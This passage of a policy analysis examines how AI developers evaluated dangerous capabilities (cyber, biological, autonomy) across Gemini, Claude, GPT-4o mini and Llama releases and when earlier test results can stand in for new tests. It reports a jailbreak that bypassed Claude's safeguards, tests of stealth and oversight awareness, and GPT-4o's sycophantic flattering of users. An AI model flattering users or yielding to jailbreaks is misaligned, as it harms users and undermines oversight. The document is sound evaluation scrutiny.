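| Medium | 4 of 28 | 14% |
| Hard | 1 of 12 | 8% |
| All | 11 of 50 | 22% |

Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model lacked the offensive skills to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". The scores support that view and are the best public evidence that Google's decision to release the model was sound in this domain. Google could have cited the scores in the card a month later but did not.

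The test is limited evidence about the model most people used, because it covered the experimental version and Google released an improved one in February. It also covered only cyberattack, so it does not measure how much the model could help with a biological weapon.

Later reports show why even a reassuring score is worth publishing. Google's technical report on the next generation, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), states that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 12 hard challenges. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12. These are probably the same 12 challenges that 2.0 Flash attempted, because Google based its later benchmark on Rodriguez and colleagues' framework, though the number of attempts and the agent software may have differed. If they are the same, Google's best published result rose from 1 to 11 in less than a year. Someone who knew the first result could have seen by mid-2025 that scores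 were approaching the maximum.

Google's older cyber tests were much less informative. Google reported that scores on two easier sets of challenges changed little between the 2.0 and 2.5 models because both generations were already near the top. A third set, from the training site Hack the Box, was still too difficult for the 2.5 models to show much. If Google relied on these tests for 2.0 Flash in 2024, it would have learned only that the model was somewhere between a beginner and an expert.

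### Was the 2024 framework in force?

When Google released the experimental model, it still treated its framework as a pilot and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. That date had arguably arrived by the general release in February, one day after Google published version 2.0 of the framework.

If we apply the 2024 triggers anyway, outsiders cannot check the 6x compute trigger because Google published no compute ratio for 2.0 Flash. Under the calendar reading of the three-month clause, an evaluation was due in December unless Google had run one since September. The trial run that Dragan and colleagues described in May was too early to count, and Google does not appear to have said when it next ran the tests.

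If the statement in the card is accurate, Google ran the evaluations, so none of this affects its compliance with the framework, which did not require it to publish the results. Google may therefore have done everything it set out to do under the framework without giving the public a way to judge the outcome.

### The Gemini 3 Flash cards

A year later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results to assess Gemini 3 Flash. It stated that this was justified because Flash was "less capable" than Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any Critical Capability Level.

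Readers could check the reference because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had been published the month before. It gives a result for each domain. In cyber, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, as mentioned above, and 0 of 13 in a newer set. This was enough to reach the "alert threshold", the score at which Google is warned that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. Google also used tests of stealth and situational awareness that it had introduced in a 2025 paper. Situational awareness is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is overseeing it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges.

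In the same report, Google said it runs the full set of early warning tests for the first external release of a new frontier model. It also assesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", which it judges from automated benchmarks and other capability tests. Unlike the 2024 compute trigger, this rule depends directly on what a model can do. But Google decides what counts as "material" and gave no numerical threshold.

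The 2026 Flash cards show how it has applied the rule. The dates are those in Google's list.

| Model | Date of card | Full results Google relied on | Other frontier safety tests reported for the Flash model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Cyber |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Cyber |
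| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Its own | Not needed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | None beyond a general comparison |

Every reference for dangerous capabilities leads in one step to a model with a published table of results. References for other topics are much harder to follow. For example, a reader who wants to know about the architecture of Gemini 3.8 Flash has to go back through five earlier cards, ending with the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

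Google changed its reason for relying on another model in May 2026. It had previously called the Flash model less capable, but in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) it argued that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the areas covered by the framework. Google called Gemini 3.1 Pro its "most generally capable model", but its own table shows 3.5 Flash ahead on several benchmarks, including 76.2% against 70.3% on a test of coding in a command-line terminal.

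Google ran extra tests only for cyberattack, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains why. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. It calls this a "safety buffer". Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold in every domain except cyber, so the buffer covered later models in the other domains.

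This reasoning was weaker for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). The results for 3.1 Pro were by then five months old, and the new model scored much higher on some tests. It scored 49% to 3.1 Pro's 12% on long software engineering tasks, and 63.9% to 42.6% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. Machine-learning research is one of the framework's own domains, yet Google again reported no material increase in any domain, and the card includes no measurements to support that claim.

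Google then tested the next model in full. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published 23 days later, reports that the model reached the alert thresholds for both cyber and CBRN. Some of the experts who tested it obtained accurate and usable information on every stage of two CBRN scenarios. Google placed it below the critical level because its average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get some of the details.

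Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold in February. Gemini 3.7 Flash is based on 3.6 Flash, which is based on 3.5 Flash, so one of those earlier models may already have crossed the threshold without Google reporting it. We can't be sure, because Google revised its framework in April 2026 and the old and new thresholds may not be equivalent. Google had also strengthened its CBRN and cyber safeguards for 3.6 Flash, which would have reduced the risk if that model had crossed the threshold.

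Relying on earlier results is harder to justify for the latest model, by Google's own logic. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on the results for 3.7 Flash, published 20 days earlier. But 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold in two domains, so the safety buffer covered neither of them. For 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, Google had responded to the cyber alert with further tests and reported the conclusion. For 3.8 Flash, it reported only that its assessments had found no material increase over 3.7 Flash. That may well be true given the short interval, but a small increase could bring a model already close to a critical level up to it, and Google did not say how large an increase it would count as material.

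## How far did capabilities move in these releases?

The five releases moved capabilities by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini was less capable than GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat their companies' previous best models on most tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on science questions but better on software repair.

Most of the evidence comes from general benchmarks, which do not test dangerous capabilities directly. The main exception is the upgraded Sonnet, which the American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested before its release. They found a large gain over the original Sonnet on general reasoning tasks but little or none in hacking.

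### Scores on general benchmarks

MMLU tests general knowledge, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, MATH tests competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified tests fixing real software bugs. Each cell in the table gives the new model's score first, in per cent.

| Release | Compared with | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | 88.3 / 85.7 | 59.4 / 50.4 | 71.1 / 60.1 | 33.4 / 22.2 |
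| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 82.0 / 88.7 | 40.2 / 53.6 | 70.2 / 76.6 | Not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.3 / 88.3 | 65.0 / 59.4 | 78.3 / 71.1 | 49.0 / 33.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.3 / 88.3 | 41.6 / 59.4 | 69.2 / 71.1 | 40.6 / 33.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.6 / 75.8 (MMLU-Pro, a harder version) | 60.1 / 59.1 | 90.9 / 86.5 | Not reported |

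Only OpenAI publicly cited its assessment of another model, so the other rows use the most capable model the company had already released. The first four rows come from Anthropic's October addendum, which includes OpenAI's figures for its own models. The last row comes from Google DeepMind's model card.

These scores are only indirect evidence of dangerous capability. GPQA covers biology and chemistry, but someone making a biological weapon also needs practical laboratory skill, which written questions can't measure. SWE-bench is close to the tests Anthropic used for autonomy, but it tests fixing bugs rather than breaking into networks. Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. The upgraded Sonnet gained one point on MMLU and almost 16 on SWE-bench, so MMLU alone would have suggested that little had changed.

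**GPT-4o mini** scored below GPT-4o on all seven benchmarks for which Anthropic's addendum and OpenAI's launch post together give both models' scores. The gap was 13.4 points on GPQA but only 3 on HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs. None of the seven requires a model to use tools over many steps, as a cyberattack would. The scores are good evidence that GPT-4o was stronger in knowledge and short problems. The main evidence that it was also stronger on longer tasks is METR's chart in the GPT-4o system card. Neither the benchmarks nor the chart shows how large the gap was in biology or hacking.

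**Claude 3.5 Haiku** scored below the original Sonnet on nearly every capability benchmark in the addendum. The two exceptions were SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic's internal coding evaluation, which both require many steps of work on an existing body of code. On HumanEval, which requires only short pieces of code, Haiku scored 88.1% and the original Sonnet 92.0%. On TAU-bench, which tests whether a model can use software tools to handle customer service requests, Haiku solved 51.0% of retail cases against 62.6% for the original Sonnet, and 22.8% of airline cases against 36.0%.

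Haiku had therefore improved at extended work on software, rather than at coding or tool use in general. This skill matters for autonomy. It might also help an attacker look for flaws in a program, but none of these benchmarks tests that.

**The two Sonnet releases** each brought a clear improvement, and the combined gain was large. In under eight months, they more than doubled the SWE-bench Verified score of Claude 3 Opus, the last Claude model with detailed dangerous-capability results. The score on Anthropic's internal coding evaluation rose from 38% to 78%. However, the October upgrade scored slightly lower on a test of reading documents, falling from 95.2% to 94.2%.

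Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on 10 of the 13 benchmarks in Google's model card. Its largest gain was on unpublished competition mathematics problems, from 52.0% to 63.5%. It scored about the same as the older model on Python code generation, with 34.5% against 34.2%. Its only large drop was in understanding million-token inputs, from 82.6% to 70.5%.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* reports hacking scores only for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they do not show how much it improved on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

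### How the government institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI compared the upgraded Sonnet with the original version, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview, though not every model took every test. They had access to a pre-release version of the upgraded Sonnet for a limited time. They first ran trial tests to find and fix set-up problems, then ran the full tests.

In most tests, the model worked as an agent. Software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps taken so far. The model proposed an action, such as running a command. The software carried out the action on an isolated computer and added the result to the record. This cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

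The institutes tuned this set-up mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with the OpenAI models, which might have done better with software designed for those models.

The table gives the main results. The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much a score might have differed with another sample of similar tasks.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Original Sonnet | GPT-4o |
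|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges, average success per attempt | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.3% ± 6.4 | 19.0% ± 5.4 |
| UK: 29 hacking challenges for a technical non-expert, solved in at least one of ten attempts | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| UK: 14 hacking challenges for a security apprentice, solved in at least one of ten attempts | 36% | 29% | 0% |
| US: 9 tasks in improving machine-learning models, average score | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 22.5% ± 6.3 |
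| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| UK: machine-learning tasks | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 29% | 35% |

### Cyber: little change from the original Sonnet

The American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional-level hacking competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges (32.5%) at least once, while the original Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14.

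The standard errors in the table are large because the challenges vary widely in difficulty. But both versions of Sonnet attempted the same challenges, so comparing them one challenge at a time removes most of that variation. By this calculation, the upgrade raised the average success rate by about 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. That is good evidence that the upgrade brought no large gain on this set.

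No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. This gives a rough upper limit on what the upgraded Sonnet could do alone with this set-up.

The British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 that outside or in-house experts had developed privately. It defined a technical non-expert as someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience. At apprentice level, the scores of 36% and 29% represent five and four solved challenges out of 14. The standard error of each score is about 13 points, so the difference is no evidence of a real gain.

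The upgraded model seemed better at exploiting known types of weakness at the non-expert level, where it solved 14 of 17 challenges and the original solved 10. This fits Anthropic's statement that the model had improved at certain types of hacking challenge. However, the upgraded model failed all eight challenges at apprentice level or harder that required planning or carrying out an attack in several stages.

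British testers then examined some of the failures by hand to see how much help the model needed. In one hard challenge, the model consistently found two of the three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the third, which involved cryptography, even with hints. In an easier challenge, testers gave it the correct strategy and a partly written program, and it still could not produce a working attack. These failures are more informative than a low score alone because they make it less likely that the model needed only a small hint to succeed.

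### Biology: the effect of tools

For biology, the American institute used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research tasks. The sets covered DNA and protein sequences, molecular cloning, laboratory protocols, scientific figures, and tables. The institute considered the first three particularly relevant to biological risk.

With the tools provided, the upgraded Sonnet was slightly better than PhD-level experts on sequences, about as good on tables, and significantly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a short summary of their joint evaluation, US AISI and UK AISI described the upgraded Sonnet's results as comparable to those of the other models. They charted the biology scores and standard errors without listing the numbers, so readers can see that the change from the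 original Sonnet was modest but not its exact size.

On the sequence questions, the model did significantly worse than the experts when unaided. It did better than them when testers let it write and run Python programs with packages for handling DNA sequences and designing primers, the short strands of DNA used to copy a chosen stretch. The same tools had no clear effect on the cloning questions. A developer that tested only the model's unaided knowledge would have underestimated what an ordinary user with free software could do with it.

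None of these questions was about weapons. They test skills that both vaccine researchers and attackers need. Their multiple-choice format also lets a model eliminate wrong answers, which nobody can do in a laboratory. The British institute also tested the model in biology but did not publish its findings. There is therefore no public measurement of how much the upgrade changed the model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

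### Software and AI development: uneven gains

The American institute gave each model nine machine-learning tasks, such as training a system to recognise sea creatures in photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57.3%, against 46.2% for the original, a gain the institute did not find statistically significant. The institutes' overview gives 48% for the best comparison model, slightly more than their detailed results. The upgraded Sonnet scored higher than the original on six of the nine tasks, but on one it fell from 46.9% to 9.9%.

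The British tests had more varied results. The average on software engineering rose by only two points, which is surprising after a gain of almost 16 on SWE-bench Verified, but results on individual tasks moved a lot in both directions. The model's success in repairing small software libraries, the kind of work SWE-bench measures, rose from 60% to 95%. Its success in building a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface to steal users' access keys fell from 50% to 20%, though this could be due to chance, since there were about 20 attempts across the models compared.

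The clearest improvement was in general reasoning tasks, where success rose from 29% to 47%. Among these tasks, success at working out which activities were profitable rose from 30% to 87%, and success at finding answers in saved copies of websites and papers rose from 17% to 46%. These tasks are harmless in themselves, but an agent trying to survive on its own, or to gather information on a target, would need the same skills.

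Some of the British figures may be biased. The testers ran some tasks fewer times than intended, and they may have counted some technical faults as failures by the model. A difference of two or three points on these tests is therefore very weak evidence of a real change, but these problems are less likely to explain an 18-point gain in general reasoning.

### Could users reach these capabilities?

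The safeguards on the upgraded Sonnet did little to stop a determined user from reaching its capabilities. British testers tried an unchanged jailbreak that they had developed for the original Sonnet. Within five attempts, it obtained answers to 97.8% of a set of questions about crime, hacking, and chemical and biological weapons. Accuracy on GPQA was 60.6% without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it, so the jailbreak barely affected the model's ability. The capability scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what an attacker could have used.

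The same testers gave the upgraded Sonnet harmful tasks to carry out with simulated tools. When it complied, it did no better than the original. It often failed to look up web pages, or explained why a tool had returned an error instead of trying another approach.

The institutes stressed that their findings were preliminary and did not show whether the model was safe to release. They tried only a narrow range of tasks, largely with one type of agent, and spent far less than it would cost to have people do the same work. Users with more time would probably get better results. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between the two versions, since both had the same tools and limits. Overall, the evaluation supports Anthropic's decision not to require ASL-3 safeguards for cyber risk, but it provides much less evidence about biological risk.

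### METR's measurements of autonomy

METR also assessed the upgraded Sonnet in 2024. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) compares it with several other models on 83 tasks in hacking, AI research, general software engineering and autonomous replication. METR timed human experts on most of the tasks, then ran each model at least five times on almost every task. It used the successes and failures to estimate the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, at which a model would succeed half the time.

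DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, could complete tasks slightly over 30 minutes long half the time. METR judged it to be level with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, below the upgraded Sonnet and significantly above GPT-4o. The October upgrade therefore raised Sonnet's general ability to work on its own, even though the government institutes found little change in its hacking ability. But the improvement was limited, since no model METR compared could manage tasks longer than 20 minutes when the required success rate was 80%.

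METR also gave each model several hours on each of six harder AI research tasks. DeepSeek-V3 performed roughly as well as Claude 3 Opus, and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did substantially better. This is the most direct public evidence on the June release, and it suggests that Anthropic's cheaper model was well ahead of Opus in AI research, which the company later made the basis of its own autonomy threshold. The comparison is a little uneven, because METR ran the original Sonnet only twice on one of the tasks and used different agent software for different models.

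METR designed its main tasks to be easier than real autonomous crime or replication, so a model that fails them probably lacks dangerous autonomy, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. METR also warned that the tasks were cleaner and more self-contained than real work, that few took people more than four hours, and that it had timed only a small number of people on each. These problems make the 30-minute figure uncertain. They affect the ranking less, but METR spent less effort getting good results from DeepSeek-V3 than from other models, so DeepSeek-V3 may deserve a higher place relative to the two Sonnets.

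### How capability can rise without much training compute

Most of these improvements need not have required a much larger training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement that developers or users can add to a finished model: tools, better prompts, agent software, methods of choosing among several answers, and generated training data. To compare them, they asked how much more training compute would have produced the same gain:

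compute-equivalent gain = (compute a model would need to do as well without the improvement) ÷ (compute of the model that has it)

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems unaided and 60% with a calculator. If a model trained with five times the compute would solve 60% unaided, the calculator improves performance on that set as much as a 5x increase in training compute.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the improvements they surveyed were equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 5x, and some by more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A single successful technique could therefore exceed the 4x increase in effective compute at which Anthropic would run a full evaluation, without appearing in the training compute.

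Those figures need some caution because the study drew on published results instead of new experiments, and each gain applies to a particular benchmark. A calculator that gives a model a 5x gain in arithmetic may give it none in virology, so multiplying several gains together doesn't show how much more powerful the model has become overall. The study also predates all five releases, and developers now build many of these techniques into their models before launch, which leaves less for users to add.

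More recent results show the same mechanisms, but don't express the gains in terms of compute. METR's 2025 report describes how changing the agent software significantly improved DeepSeek-V3. At each step, the new software had the model draft a plan and propose six commands, three based on the plan and three ignoring it. The model then scored each command twice, and the software ran the one with the highest average. This let the model discard some of its bad ideas without being retrained. METR thought that basic training for agent work could improve the model's abilities significantly further.

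A user can also get better results by using more computation when running a model. In Anthropic's tests on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the original Sonnet solved 9.6% of the problems with one answer each and 16.7% when Anthropic took the most common of 64 answers. The upgraded Sonnet solved 16.0% with one answer. On this test, a user willing to pay for 64 answers could therefore have matched the October upgrade's single-answer score in June. Reasoning models such as o1 instead use the extra computation for a longer chain of reasoning.

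Extra computation helps a model that sometimes finds the right approach, but does little for one that lacks a necessary skill. METR found that DeepSeek-V3 needed a 16-hour budget to match o1's one-hour performance on AI research tasks. In the American hacking tests, cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the upgraded Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point.

Small models can also gain ability through distillation, in which a developer trains the small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs on many questions or tasks. The small model benefits from the computation that went into the larger one without repeating it, so its own training compute can understate its ability. Distillation may have contributed to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Gemini 2.0 Flash, but their developers did not mention it in the respective launch post, addendum and model card. Without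 that information or a measurement of the gain, outsiders can't tell how much of each model's ability came from a larger one.

Haiku's scores are consistent with some kind of targeted training. A small model has less room to store facts, which would explain why it scored almost 18 points below the original Sonnet on GPQA. Working methods, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, may take up less room and be easier to teach after the main training run. The upgraded Sonnet's scores fit a similar explanation. It scored 88.7% on one version of MMLU, the same as the original, while its success at fixing software rose by almost half.

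## When can one model's results stand in for tests of another?

Capabilities moved unevenly across the five releases, but it does not follow that every release needed a full set of new tests. A developer can skip a test if results from a reference model already answer the question. The argument runs as follows:

1. The developer tested the reference model well enough to find out what it could do.
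2. The reference model fell short of the capability threshold by a known margin.
3. In the risk domain, the new model is no more capable than the reference model, or is ahead of it by less than the margin.
4. The new model is therefore below the threshold too.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so any dispute has to be about the evidence for them.

It is hard to say when a model has been tested well enough. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), testers should look for the score a model would reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and computation as a motivated attacker would use. But there is always another way to raise a score, so there is no obvious stopping point. Testers could be safer by trying harder than any likely attacker, though the paper describes this as probably too cautious to be a good use of effort. Developers therefore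 stop at some point and have to allow for what they may have missed.

### How the five releases fit the argument

| Release | Most suitable reference model | Published on the reference model's margin | Published on the comparison in risk domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Thresholds and some results; in biology, only that the gain was under 25% | That the new model did better, but not by how much |
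| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Scores, three weeks late, without a number for the medium threshold | One chart of METR's results |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | That it was below the thresholds, without figures | That the new model did better, but not by how much |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Anthropic did not name one | That it did not need ASL-3 safeguards, without figures | Nothing |
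| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

OpenAI could probably have supported every premise for GPT-4o mini by citing GPT-4o, and Anthropic could probably have done the same for Haiku by citing the upgraded Sonnet.

Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more capable than their reference models, so the earlier results can stand in for tests of them only if the reference models fell below the threshold by a margin larger than the gain in capability. Anthropic tested both versions directly and did not have to rely on this argument, but readers have too few figures to check whether it would hold. The one margin they can estimate is not reassuring, because Opus may have passed two of its five autonomy tasks, and passing a third would have put it at the threshold.

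### How large a gain is acceptable?

Suppose the threshold is 60 points and the reference model scored 35. The test could be off by 5 points either way, and the developer thinks better elicitation might have added up to 10. The reference model's ability could then be as high as 35 + 5 + 10 = 50, which leaves a margin of 10 points. A new version needs its own test unless the developer can show that it has gained less than 10 points over the reference model.

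The developer also has to know the gain. If it estimates the gain from general benchmarks, with a possible error of 5 points, it can accept an estimated gain of less than 5. It could get a firmer answer by running the original test on the new version, where any score below 45 would do, but that is the fresh test it hoped to avoid.

The margin has to cover the combined change from every update since the reference model. If the margin is 10 points, three updates of 4 points each exceed it with a total of 12, so the third needs a test even though no single update came close to 10.

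Now suppose the reference model scored 50. Its ability could be as high as 65, so the developer can't rule out that it is over the threshold. The argument would therefore fail even for a new model identical to it. It could work for a smaller model only if the developer showed that the smaller model was more than 5 points weaker. The developer's best option is to test the reference model more thoroughly. If further elicitation raised its score to 52 and left only 1 point of doubt, the upper limit would be 52 + 5 + 1 = 58, and the developer would again have a margin of 2 points.

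These numbers are invented, but an experiment by METR (2024) gives some idea of how large the elicitation allowance should be. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple website. With the same basic agent software, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time. METR put the gain at 26 points before rounding, about as much as its best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised success only to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

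An allowance of 10 points therefore looks reasonable for a model that has already had competent post-training, but much too small for one that has had none. METR was careful not to claim more. It had chosen tasks on which these agents were likely to differ, which may exaggerate the gains. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and dangerous tasks may be further from what OpenAI had trained the model to do, so there may be more room for improvement on those tasks.

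Developers rarely explain how they set such an allowance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25% on this point and recommended more detail on the enhancements and forecasts behind its "safety buffer". Even specialists find this forecasting difficult. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, an early attempt to predict these gains as multiples of training compute, carries a disclaimer that much of it is guesswork.

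### The case for lighter testing, and the objections

**Models were far below the thresholds in 2024.** GPT-4o failed every full replication trial, and the upgraded Sonnet solved none of the hardest American hacking challenges. In the example above, these models would be nearer 5 than 35, and a new version could have gained 20 points or more without raising serious questions. This is the developers' best argument, and it is better supported for hacking and autonomy than for biology, where the published results give less evidence of how far models were from the threshold.

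One objection is that small changes between models add up, as they did over the two Sonnet releases. Developers can address this by always comparing new models with the last fully tested one, but only if they keep track of the total change since then.

Another objection is that better tools also make old models more capable, so the reference result goes out of date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that someone may discover a new technique after a model's release and show that its safeguards were insufficient. In 2023, Anthropic planned to stop offering a deployed model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks if the model turned out to be able to pass the dangerous-capability tests. Because of its safety buffer, the company expected that it usually would not have to withdraw the model altogether.

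A developer could fairly reply that, because old results become outdated, it should retest the reference model on a schedule rather than test each new small model. One good retest could cover a whole family. I find this convincing, but it means a developer can't keep citing the same result indefinitely.

**Thorough tests take scarce expert time.** Anthropic expected an ASL-3 model to need at least "many dozens of hours" of adversarial testing per topic by world-class specialists before deployment. Few people know enough about pathogens to do this work, and if they spend a month on a cheaper version of a model they have just tested, they have less time to design better tests for the next flagship.

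The demand on experts' time is a good reason to leave out trials with specialists, but it is a poor reason to run no tests at all and no reason to withhold results. Automated questions and hacking challenges cost little to run again once someone has written them. They are too crude to settle whether a model close to a threshold has crossed it, but they are good enough for a model far below it, which is where developers say their 2024 models were.

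**Testers learn little by repeating a test on a weaker model after a stronger one has failed it.** For example, if a large model can't troubleshoot a virology experiment, a smaller model's failure at the same task adds almost no information.

But a model that is weaker in one area can be stronger in another. Claude 3.5 Haiku was worse than the original Sonnet at science but better at repairing software, so "weaker" has to mean weaker at the dangerous task. Developers can reply that causing a catastrophe usually requires several skills, so a model that has improved at only one will still fail. This argument works fairly well for biological weapons, which require a lot of specialist knowledge that small models tend to lack. It works less well for cyberattacks, because so much of the work is coding.

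Attackers can also use cheap models at greater scale. Suppose a large model breaks into a certain kind of system in 10% of attempts and costs $1 per attempt, while a small model succeeds in 2% and costs 5 cents. For $1, an attacker can make 20 attempts with the small model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, compared with 10% for the large model at the same cost.

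Giving a small model more attempts may not make up for its weaknesses, because attempts are often not independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is easy when breaking into a computer and very hard when growing a virus. Extra attempts therefore matter mainly for hacking, fraud and propaganda. In those areas, a developer could account for them by giving the small model as many attempts as the larger model's budget would buy, though that requires testing the small model.

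### Smaller siblings and upgraded versions

The argument suits a smaller sibling, a model from the same generation made by similar methods. If the developer is confident that the reference model is below the threshold, it needs to show only that the sibling is no better at the dangerous tasks, and doesn't need to know the exact margin. Google used this form of the argument when it relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results for Gemini 3 Flash. The main danger is that a small model may not be a sibling. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was newer than the original Sonnet, and o3-mini was newer than o1.

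Another model's results are harder to use for an upgrade, because developers usually release upgrades for being better. The developer needs to know both the margin and the gain in each risk domain, and the natural way to measure the gain is to test the upgrade. General benchmarks are an unreliable substitute. SWE-bench Verified would have overstated the change in cyber risk for the October Sonnet, and could just as easily understate it for another upgrade.

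Anthropic's 2023 policy partly addressed this problem. It classed a model as ASL-3 if the model already had a dangerous capability or could gain one through post-training costing less than 1% of the total training cost. A sound finding that the original Sonnet was below ASL-3 should therefore have covered any upgrade Anthropic could make to it within that limit. However, the definition included only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, and an upgrade may be better because the company has since found a new one.

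Reusing an earlier version's test results for an upgrade is most defensible when the two versions are nearly the same, as when OpenAI carried over some results from a slightly earlier version of o3-mini. Even then, the developer has to know the difference is small.

### An update that OpenAI expected to be subtle

OpenAI misjudged the size of such a difference in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, rolled out on 24 and 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company began to reverse the update on 28 April.

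OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had expected "a fairly subtle update" and had not actively announced it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

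This is good evidence that a developer can misjudge how much an update has changed a model, and that checking changes separately may not reveal their combined effect. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, each with new post-training, so it had many chances to make this kind of mistake.

The GPT-4o sycophancy episode provides no evidence about dangerous capability. Sycophancy is a tendency, and GPT-4o could already flatter people. Doing so more often does not make a model better at designing a pathogen or breaking into a network, and OpenAI's account includes no scores for either skill before or after the update. OpenAI also missed the sycophancy because it had no test for it, but it did have tests for biological and cyber risk.

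OpenAI wrote that it checks for severe harms in "potentially frontier models", so someone has to judge beforehand whether an update might qualify. If staff expect an update to be subtle, they may not run the tests that could prove them wrong. OpenAI did not say whether it had run these tests on the April update.

### Open weights and Meta's Llama models

Mistakes are harder to correct when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The developer can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a way to draw more capability out of it, and users can remove its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning could almost certainly strip out refusal training for less than 1% of the training cost. Because attackers can keep working on the model for years, a developer of open models needs to leave a larger margin for capabilities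 that its own tests didn't draw out. However, outsiders can run any tests the developer left out.

Meta released several open models in late 2024, after testing Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and cyber risk. It treated them differently:

| Model | Relation to Llama 3.1 | Chemical and biological risk | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, September | Smaller siblings | Relied on tests of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | Relied on tests of Llama 3.1 405B |
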